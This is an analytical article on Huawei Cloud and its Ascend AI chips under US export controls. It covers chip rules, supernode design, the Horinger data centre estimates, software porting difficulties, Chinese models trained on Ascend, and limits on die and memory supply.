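# Huawei Cloud and China's supply of AI computing under US export controls

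## US chip controls and China's turn to Huawei

Huawei Cloud is the computing-rental business of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones. Customers use its machines remotely and pay for what they use. Many of those machines run on Ascend, Huawei's own family of artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips from Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market. Ascend has become the main Chinese replacement.

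Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures most of them. Huawei sells servers built from the chips to other companies and rents out the same hardware through its cloud. This makes its relations with its customers awkward. *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, points out that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all buy Ascend chips and compete with Huawei in cloud computing and AI models. Some of them are developing their own chips to depend less on Huawei.

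### What the chips do and how US rules measure them

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Running the model mostly means multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip performs thousands of these operations at once, reading the numbers from fast memory mounted beside it.

Developers need such chips for both training and inference. In training, the chips repeatedly pass data through the model, measure the error and adjust the weights. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results, and lasts weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a query. Each query takes far less arithmetic than training, but the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every few characters of output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) explains that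 memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) therefore often matters more for inference than calculating speed.

US regulators rate a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP: its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

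TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by bit length, stays the same. The main paragraph of entry 3A090 on the US control list covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they have at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre of silicon. This prevents sellers from avoiding the rule by splitting a large chip design into several smaller chips.

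Analysts often convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak performance. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), so it counts as roughly 0.8 H100-equivalents. The conversion overstates the performance of weaker chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that the 910C delivered about 60% of the H100's performance in practice.

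### The rules from 2019 to early 2026

Washington acted against Huawei before it acted against China as a whole. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which meant that nobody could send it US-regulated goods, software or technology without a licence. Brookings attributes the decision to a fear that the world's 5G phone networks would come to depend on Huawei equipment. Huawei could still order chips from factories outside the United States, so in 2020 the department extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools or software. Practically every advanced factory uses such tools. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had made the first Ascend processors, had to stop supplying Huawei, and Huawei turned to SMIC. In September 2023 Huawei announced a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre-class processor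 made by SMIC, several years behind TSMC's best.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 7 October, widened the target of US controls from one company to all of China. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The rule required licences for advanced AI chips bound for any buyer in China, starting at about the level of Nvidia's A100 of 2020, and restricted the equipment for making such chips. Its stated purpose was to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance programmes. It also greatly expanded Huawei's potential market, because every Chinese AI developer that had been content with Nvidia became a possible customer for Huawei's Ascend chips.

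The 2022 limits applied only to chips that exceeded thresholds for both calculating speed and the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link test with the simpler TPP limits described above. It also extended the controls to the foreign offices of companies headquartered in China, and set a presumption of denial for their licence applications.

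Nvidia answered with the H20, whose calculating power fell below the new limits but whose memory remained fast, which made it useful for inference. It earned $12–15 billion from H20 sales to China in 2024, by Brookings' account. When DeepSeek released its much-admired models in January 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more H20s to run them. In April 2025 the Trump administration shut off the supply, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The change did not appear in the published regulation. Officials privately told chip companies that they would also need a licence for any chip with memory bandwidth above 1.1 terabytes per second, whatever its TPP, the Council on Foreign Relations notes. (A public rule of December 2024 had already restricted high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.)

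The US government then reversed its policy. In July 2025 the Commerce Department said it would license the H20, and the Washington Examiner reported that the government would take 15% of the proceeds. In December President Trump also approved the H200, which matches the H100's processing power, has faster memory and has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The Federal Register (2026) published the terms on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that US customers will face no delay, and its shipments to China may not exceed half of what it has sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The easier terms apply only to exports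 from the United States. Nvidia therefore had to route chips made in Asia through the country, where the government collected a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

### Chips rented abroad

All these rules governed hardware shipments. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent one in another country, and as late as December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations described such rentals as permitted. ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly leased Nvidia chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere.

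The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), targets this practice. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

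Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That equals about 760 H100 chips, at 15,800 each, which is small by the standards of AI training. Linked data centres count together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites. A centre that bought its chips to serve other customers also needs a licence if it later turns to Chinese customers.

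Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show a user. ByteDance's main business depends on these systems.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. It also narrows the ways foreign factories can show that a chip ordered by a Chinese designer falls outside the controls. Huawei lost access to those factories in 2020, so this change affects its Chinese rivals more. Finally, the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had never enforced.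 BIS had announced the repeal in May 2025, the same month it warned that using Ascend chips might break US law.

### Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese

Chinese government restrictions, as well as US controls, kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips. When Washington again allowed sales in July 2025, the companies largely did not return to Nvidia. Chinese authorities told them to avoid the H20, citing security concerns, and then withheld permission to buy the H200. Brookings reports that by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had sold none of the H200s that Washington had approved for ten Chinese buyers. The two governments' conditions also conflicted. US officials required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

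Brookings offers several explanations for Beijing's stance. Washington had approved the H20, banned it and approved it again within a few months, and Chinese officials did not want to build an industry on chips that could be cut off again. China had also protected a weaker domestic product before. It kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years, at some cost to its own merchants, while its UnionPay network grew strong enough to compete.

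The Council on Foreign Relations instead saw Beijing's refusal of the H20 as almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Neither account fully explains what has happened since. Beijing kept refusing after Washington offered the much better H200, which suggests that it was not simply bargaining. But by the autumn of 2026 substantial numbers of Nvidia chips were entering China, so the refusal was not absolute.

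The two forces are also hard to separate, since part of Beijing's distrust came from the American controls, but the timing helps somewhat to distinguish them. Until April 2025, US denial was the main force, and Chinese companies bought whatever Nvidia was still allowed to sell them. From July 2025, China's limits on Nvidia's sales were usually tighter than the American ones.

### Who sells AI chips in China

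Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. The forecast is based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. Demand jumped in April, when DeepSeek released its V4 model. DeepSeek had tuned the model for Huawei's Ascend chips and for CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA programming software. Prices of the Ascend 950PR, Huawei's newest chip at the time, reportedly rose by about 20%.

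In late September Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. He relied on Huawei's own data and said reliable figures on Nvidia's share were hard to gather, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying The Register. Xu also conceded that Huawei's chips are slower than imported ones and that the company cannot make enough of them even for Chinese customers.

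The brokerage Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at about 66% in 2024. In the spring of 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it "zero". Sales then recovered briefly, as Nvidia shipped small batches of H200s over the summer and sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the shipments had stopped and that the company's forecast included no more of them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) reported the same for Fox Business in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

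Judging by these figures, Xu's claim is believable for the year as a whole, though Huawei's lead over Nvidia was smaller than the claim implies. Huawei's $12 billion averages $3 billion a quarter, and Nvidia came close to that as soon as both governments let some chips through. Huawei shipped more in the second half of the year, so its lead in the autumn was probably wider than the average suggests. The revenue figures also exclude Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or get from smugglers.

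### Do the controls hasten self-reliance?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that US chip controls help Huawei, and said in 2026 that US export policy had "already largely backfired". The reasoning is that a new chip is hard to sell because programmers have written their code for the established one. Chinese companies had little reason to put up with the immature tools for Huawei's Ascend chips while they could still buy from Nvidia. When they lost that option, they had to rewrite their software, and each rewrite made Ascend easier for the next customer to adopt. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicted this, and Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* notes that Huawei executives openly acknowledge that US policy helped them. The best single piece of evidence is that DeepSeek,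 a leading Chinese developer, gave Huawei early access to its V4 model and gave Nvidia none.

The Council on Foreign Relations concludes the opposite, that Huawei cannot catch up and the controls should stay. It compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and were due to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's 2026 chips were due to have a lower TPP than the 910C they followed. Huawei could not make up the difference by producing more chips, because even under generous assumptions its output would be only a few per cent of Nvidia's total. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* estimates that the new Ascend chips of 2026 will provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that Huawei's US competitors produce.

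Huang's side can fairly reply that Huawei, even if it is far behind, may be moving faster than it would have without the controls. Huawei's schedule has also moved up. The Council expected no Huawei chip better than the H200 before the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, but by October 2026 ServerNews was reporting that a first version of the 960 would arrive in early 2027. Brookings also argues that a country that wants to spread adequate AI through its factories and offices may not need the best chip.

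The Council's defenders also have a good reply, based on Xu's admission. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. Manufacturing limits its output because SMIC lacks the most advanced equipment, so extra demand does little to help it. Selling H200s would add to China's computing power immediately. The Council calculated that three million of them in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were far lower, since the autumn quarter's $2.4 billion spread over three million chips would be only $800 each. The UnionPay precedent also supports this side more than Brookings allows, because Beijing protected its payment network without an American embargo to provoke it.

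I find the manufacturing argument the stronger of the two for the next few years.

The limits that equipment restrictions place on Huawei weaken over time, because revenue from its Ascend chips can pay for new factories and for Chinese substitutes for the missing equipment. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has spoken of leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, recommends a middle course. It favors keeping the allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment, because they constrain Chinese chipmakers, and dropping the sweeping limits on chips, because they push customers to Huawei.

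How much the long-run effects of the controls matter depends partly on how AI develops. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, notes that many supporters of tight controls expect AI systems to build their own successors soon, which would make a lead of even a few years decisive. Huang and others expect ordinary, gradual progress, which would make China's eventual independence matter more.

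Rhodium also estimated the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to that available to Chinese firms. If Washington sells access through American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5, or to 3 if Chinese chip production grows strongly. If it enforces strict controls, the ratio reaches 12 in 2027, and in 2030 it is 17 if Chinese production is weak or 5 if it is strong. If Huang is entirely right, and strict controls alone turn weak Chinese production into strong, the United States would end the decade with the same fivefold lead as if it had sold access. Its lead would have been larger in the years between, but it would have given up the revenue, and Chinese industry would no longer need its chips.

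## How Huawei Cloud turns Ascend chips into a computing service

### The CloudMatrix 384 supernode

The weights of a leading AI model fill hundreds of gigabytes of memory, far more than one Ascend chip has. Huawei therefore builds supernodes, groups of chips connected by a network fast enough for the group to work as one machine. The CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, contains 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 general-purpose Kunpeng processors. Twelve racks hold 32 Ascend chips each, and four more hold network switches. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin et al., 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, reports that data moves less than 3% more slowly between servers than within one.

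Optical links carry the data between racks. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a count of 6,912 transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia designed a similar 256-chip system in 2022 but never produced it, because its many optical parts made it expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

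Nvidia's competing product in 2025 was the GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips. The CloudMatrix has a peak speed of about 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) with 16-bit numbers, against about 180 for Nvidia's system. Per chip, the order is reversed:

CloudMatrix 384: 300 ÷ 384 ≈ 0.78 petaflops

GB200 NVL72: 180 ÷ 72 = 2.5 petaflops

Each Ascend thus has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, and Huawei compensates by using more than five times as many. The extra chips also give the CloudMatrix 3.6 times the memory, but the system draws 4.1 times the power, or about 2.5 times as much for each calculation.

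China can support the design's power use because it has plenty of electricity. Patel and colleagues point out that since 2011 the country has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid. Yew and Wen also suggest that the power boom could help China narrow the gap in AI (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). The number of chips the design needs is a bigger problem. According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei cannot make enough Ascends, mainly because it lacks the high-bandwidth memory they need.

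### From machine to rented service

Huawei Cloud's software divides a supernode among customers. One program assigns chips according to their position in the network, and another combines chips into smaller "logical" supernodes and restarts work after a fault. Customers choose how much to manage themselves. ModelArts Lite gives them direct access to the machines, and ModelArts Standard adds tools for developing and training models. With ModelArts Studio, Huawei runs the model and customers send it queries.

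The fast network also lets the cloud pool the ordinary memory attached to its Kunpeng processors. In a test by Zuo and colleagues, eight copies of a service shared one stored copy of a model's weights instead of each needing its own. Switching to a different model took about 5 seconds, compared with about 281 seconds when each server relied on its own memory. Faster switching helps a cloud company whose customers want many different models at unpredictable times.

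### Huawei's test with DeepSeek-R1

The paper's main experiment ran DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its 671 billion weights belong to separate sub-networks called experts. The model sends each token, a piece of text a few characters long, to only a few experts, so it uses only 37 billion weights per token. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens constantly cross the network, and a supernode suits this kind of traffic.

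The engineers rented 256 of a supernode's 384 chips through ModelArts Lite. They used 96 chips to read prompts, a stage called prefill that requires a lot of arithmetic. The other 160 generated the answers one token at a time, a stage called decoding that depends more on memory. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, so these 160 chips had 320 dies, each holding one expert. The engineers also compressed the model to 8-bit numbers, and its scores on 16 standard tests stayed within about two percentage points of those of DeepSeek's own service.

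They compared their speeds with figures others had published for Nvidia chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. SGLang is open-source software for running models.

| System | Prefill, tokens per second per chip | Decoding, tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| SGLang on H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| DeepSeek's service on H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 |

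The paper's abstract gives a higher prefill speed, 6,688 tokens per second, but that figure is a projection that assumes work is perfectly balanced among the model's experts. In measured tests, the Ascend chip reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both prefill and decoding. Huawei's claim to lead rests on dividing speed by each chip's peak computing power. In decoding, this gives 1.29 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second, against 1.10 for the H100. This measure favours a chip with low peak computing power and good memory. It leaves out price, which would matter more to a customer paying for answers.

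The test shows that Ascend chips can run a large model accurately and at a useful speed, but it is weaker evidence of how they compare with Nvidia's. The H100 figure came from a different test, with more simultaneous requests and slightly slower responses, and both calculations assumed that 70% of the tokens guessed in advance would prove correct. Huawei's specialists also tuned the system for this one model. Output depended heavily on how long users would wait. It fell to 538 tokens per second per chip when the engineers cut the permitted time per token from 50 milliseconds to 15.

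### Estimating the size of Horinger

Huawei's flagship AI data centre is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power for Epoch AI from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment on a building limits how much computing the building can hold. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units, estimated how much heat they could remove, and used that to calculate how much electrical power the computers could draw.

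The analysts left out the campus's northern zone, which had too little cooling for AI servers. Four buildings elsewhere had enough cooling for 286 megawatts. Three of these appeared to be running, as the images showed evidence such as parked cars and coloured ghosting around fan blades, a sign that the fans were turning. The fourth had shown no activity, and the analysts expected it to open in December.

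Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a regularly updated record of the site, puts the three running buildings at 170 megawatts after allowing for empty racks. Epoch assumes that about 76% of the racks are full, the reported rate for the whole development zone around the campus.

The images cannot show which chips are inside, so the analysts worked out the mix from Epoch's own estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that Huawei installed chips four months after selling them. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips were in operation. Counting each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, based on Huawei's disclosures, they put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

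Epoch observed the buildings, the cooling units and the signs of activity, but it modelled the electrical capacity and assumed the number of full racks and the types of chip. Its 90% interval is therefore wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing 170 megawatts by 113,000 chips gives 1.5 kilowatts per chip, encouragingly close to the 1.4 kilowatts implied by a separate estimate of a CloudMatrix's power use.

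Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even at the top of the interval, it would have about an eighth. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one of which is Huawei's campus at Wuhu.

### The Ascend 950 cluster service

Huawei Cloud scheduled a service based on its newer Ascend 950 chips to open in China on 30 September 2026 and abroad later. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that each cluster joins 1,024 chips, has a peak speed of one exaflop (1,000 petaflops) with 8-bit numbers and twice that with 4-bit numbers, and has 256 terabytes of memory shared among its chips. The chips themselves carry at most 144 gigabytes each, or about 147 terabytes in all, so the shared total must include memory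 elsewhere in the cluster.

The new chip, the 950, appears to perform fewer operations per second than the older 910C. One exaflop across 1,024 chips is about 1,000 trillion operations per second for each 950, while the efficiency figures in Huawei's R1 test imply about 1,500 trillion for the 910C. But unlike the 910C, the 950 can work directly with the 8-bit floating-point format in which DeepSeek trains its models. The 950DT, the version with the most memory, also needs only about a third as much energy per token as the 910C, according to an estimate in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), a technical analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China.

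Huawei says customers can train large models on the service from start to finish without adapting their work to the cluster. Reliability matters because thousands of chips train in step, and one failure can hold up all the others. Huawei has separately reported 70% fewer daily training failures and 1.5 times better use of its hardware, but Cunningham points out that it gave no baseline for either figure. A 70% cut could mean going from ten failures a day to three, or from a hundred to thirty.

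### CANN and the work of switching

Programmers usually write AI models in a general framework such as PyTorch, and CANN translates their instructions for Ascend chips, as CUDA does for Nvidia's. CANN includes the driver that controls the chip, a system for running programs, and a library of ready-made routines for common operations. If the library lacks a routine that a model needs, someone has to write it or use a slower workaround.

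Zuo and colleagues describe moving existing work to Ascend as "almost friction-free", but *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports more difficulty. At the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek's V4-Flash model, one for text and one that also handled images, on a server with 16 Ascend processors. Getting them to work took twelve changes to the source code of the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models.

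Some of the faults caused crashes. Another appeared when Yu split the model into two stages on different chips. The software merged streams of data that should have stayed separate, which silently corrupted the answers. Yu also had to switch off several features meant to increase speed. Under sustained load the processors sometimes reported memory errors that stopped the service, so Yu added a program to restart it automatically.

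Both models eventually worked, and the image model matched or beat its reference scores. Yu tested only one server and did not run the same jobs on Nvidia chips. V4-Flash was also new and had an unusual design, and Yu traced many of the problems to combinations of features that nobody had tested on Ascend. An older, common model would probably be easier to run. But AI developers work mainly on new designs, so they are the customers most likely to run into these problems.

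Moving *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), an image model, to Ascend was somewhat easier. One added line of code redirected the model's CUDA commands to Ascend, but its developers still had to rebuild part of the image decoder and the code that runs the model's experts, because the originals relied on software for Nvidia-type chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and predicts that for at least the next few years Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

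### DeepSeek's experience

DeepSeek has tried to use Ascend for both training and inference. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference.

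DeepSeek's V4 model of April 2026 made more use of Ascend, but how much is uncertain. Reuters reported that the company had used Ascend chips for some of the training. That could mean pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, or post-training, the shorter stages that refine it. Much of post-training resembles inference, because the model generates many trial answers for other software to score.

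In a leaked conversation in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham calculates that these chips could plausibly answer all of DeepSeek's current queries and do much of its post-training. This does not establish that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascend chips, and the company still appears to use Nvidia chips for its most important training runs.

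DeepSeek has since become more involved with Huawei. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* cites two people familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek is helping to shape the design of future Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a plan to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre that DeepSeek is building. At about half an H100 each, they would provide some 80,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Epoch estimates Horinger has today.

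CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), a Chinese trade report, attributes the news of the plan to Bloomberg and adds that the chips will mainly do inference and that delivery may take more than a year. DeepSeek has said that a shortage of advanced computing limits its V4-Pro service, and that it expects to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes arrive in large numbers. The plan is thus good evidence that DeepSeek trusts Ascend for inference, but little evidence about whether it trusts Ascend for training.

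### Models trained on Ascend

Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip is reasonable for inference. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300, the successor to the GB200, does the work of three to five Ascends in inference and eight to ten in training a leading model. The gap is larger in training because training needs more arithmetic, where Nvidia's lead is larger, and is more affected by delays and failures.

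Chinese developers have nevertheless begun to train on domestic chips. A team led by Huawei post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) and *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Feng wrote in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were struggling with training. Later that month, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) described a growing number of laboratories trying to move earlier stages of training to domestic chips as well.

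Xing4, from the state-owned carrier China Telecom, is the clearest case of a large model trained wholly on Ascend. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. China Telecom pre-trained the released version, Xing4.1-Preview, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with Huawei's own AI framework, MindSpore, according to Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026). No part of the process used Nvidia hardware or CUDA.

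LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, was a much bigger undertaking. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active at a time, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb allows six calculations per active parameter per token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ calculations

Meituan trained LongCat on more than 50,000 domestic chips but did not name their maker. It said each chip had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes, which rules out the 910C and the 950. Cunningham concludes that they were probably Ascend 910Bs or something comparable, and that the final training run would have taken about 33 days. Meituan says it never had to restart training from an earlier version of the model. LongCat performs at about the level of Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

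A stronger candidate is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which led the rankings of openly downloadable models in June 2026. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) describes it as "powered by Huawei silicon", which could refer to training, inference or both. Z.ai has since switched on part of a one-gigawatt data centre, filled entirely with Chinese chips, to train its GLM models. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* infers from Z.ai's earlier training that Huawei is the supplier, though Bloomberg's source did not name one.

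Training a model at the level of China's best would take considerably more computing than LongCat did. Cunningham's example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which needed slightly more than twice as much if it was trained on the same amount of text. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete K3's final training run in about 49 days, or 33 to 146 depending on efficiency and failures. The same number of GB300s would theoretically need about five days. The final run may account for only a fifth of a model's total computing, because developers first test many designs on a smaller scale. Cunningham therefore estimates that a K3-sized project would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year.

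## What limits Ascend production, and how much computing power China has

To build an Ascend chip, Huawei needs one or more processing dies, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a package that joins them. It can finish only as many chips as the scarcest part allows. For years that part was the die, but now it is the memory.

### Dies from TSMC and SMIC

Many of Huawei's Ascend dies came from TSMC in Taiwan, even though US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, which use two each. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print dies, through another company, Sophgo. Huawei relied on this stock through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC expanded. Patel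 and colleagues expected it to run out by about June 2026.

SMIC cannot buy the most advanced printing machines, so it builds up its finest patterns in several passes with older ones. This is slow and gives defects more chances to appear. The share of dies that work, called the yield, depends heavily on their size. A simple model is:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

A die works only if every part of it escapes defects, so doubling its area squares its chance of survival. With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yields for the 910C's dies and the smaller ones in the 950 are:

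910C, 665 mm²: e^(−6.65 × 0.2) ≈ 26%

950, 400 mm²: e^(−4 × 0.2) ≈ 45%

A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller ones, ignoring waste at the edges. Of these, 28 of the larger dies or 79 of the smaller ones would work, so the smaller design gives about 1.7 times as much working silicon area per wafer. This probably explains why Huawei shrank the dies when it moved to a chip that depends mainly on SMIC, though a smaller die also has room for fewer arithmetic units.

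The figure of 0.2 is only an example. Epoch's illustration of a 137 mm² phone processor with a 70% yield implies a slightly worse 0.26. But manufacturers can still use some flawed dies by switching off the damaged part.

SMIC appears to have enough capacity to make Huawei's chips even with yields this low. Patel and colleagues estimated that it could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, which need 3 million dies. At the yields above, that would take about 5,000 wafers a month, roughly a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity. SMIC has used most of the rest for phone processors, which are small and therefore more profitable to make. Huawei is also equipping its own factories, and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024.

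Packaging causes further losses. People familiar with the matter partly blamed the shortage of 910Cs on the difficulty of joining two dies, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). Epoch assumes that one package in five fails. Each failure wastes working dies and, more importantly, scarce memory.

### The memory shortage

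HBM consists of ordinary memory dies that the manufacturer thins, stacks and connects vertically. The leading makers are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. On 2 December 2024 BIS announced controls on selling it to China, with full compliance due by 31 December. Buyers had expected the controls for months. China accumulated 13 million stacks by Patel and colleagues' count, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung supplied 7 million in the few weeks between the announcement and the deadline.

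A 910C uses eight stacks of 16 gigabytes (GB), so the stockpile could supply about 1.6 million chips. To find how much remained for 2026, Epoch assumed that Huawei received 80% of it and subtracted the memory in the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei had made since late 2024:

Huawei's share: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 ≈ 166 million GB

Already used, including failed packages: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million GB

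Remaining: about 45 million GB, enough for some 280,000 910Cs after packaging losses

Epoch also estimates that Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. That brings the total for 2026 to 430,000 910Cs, which would use up the stockpile.

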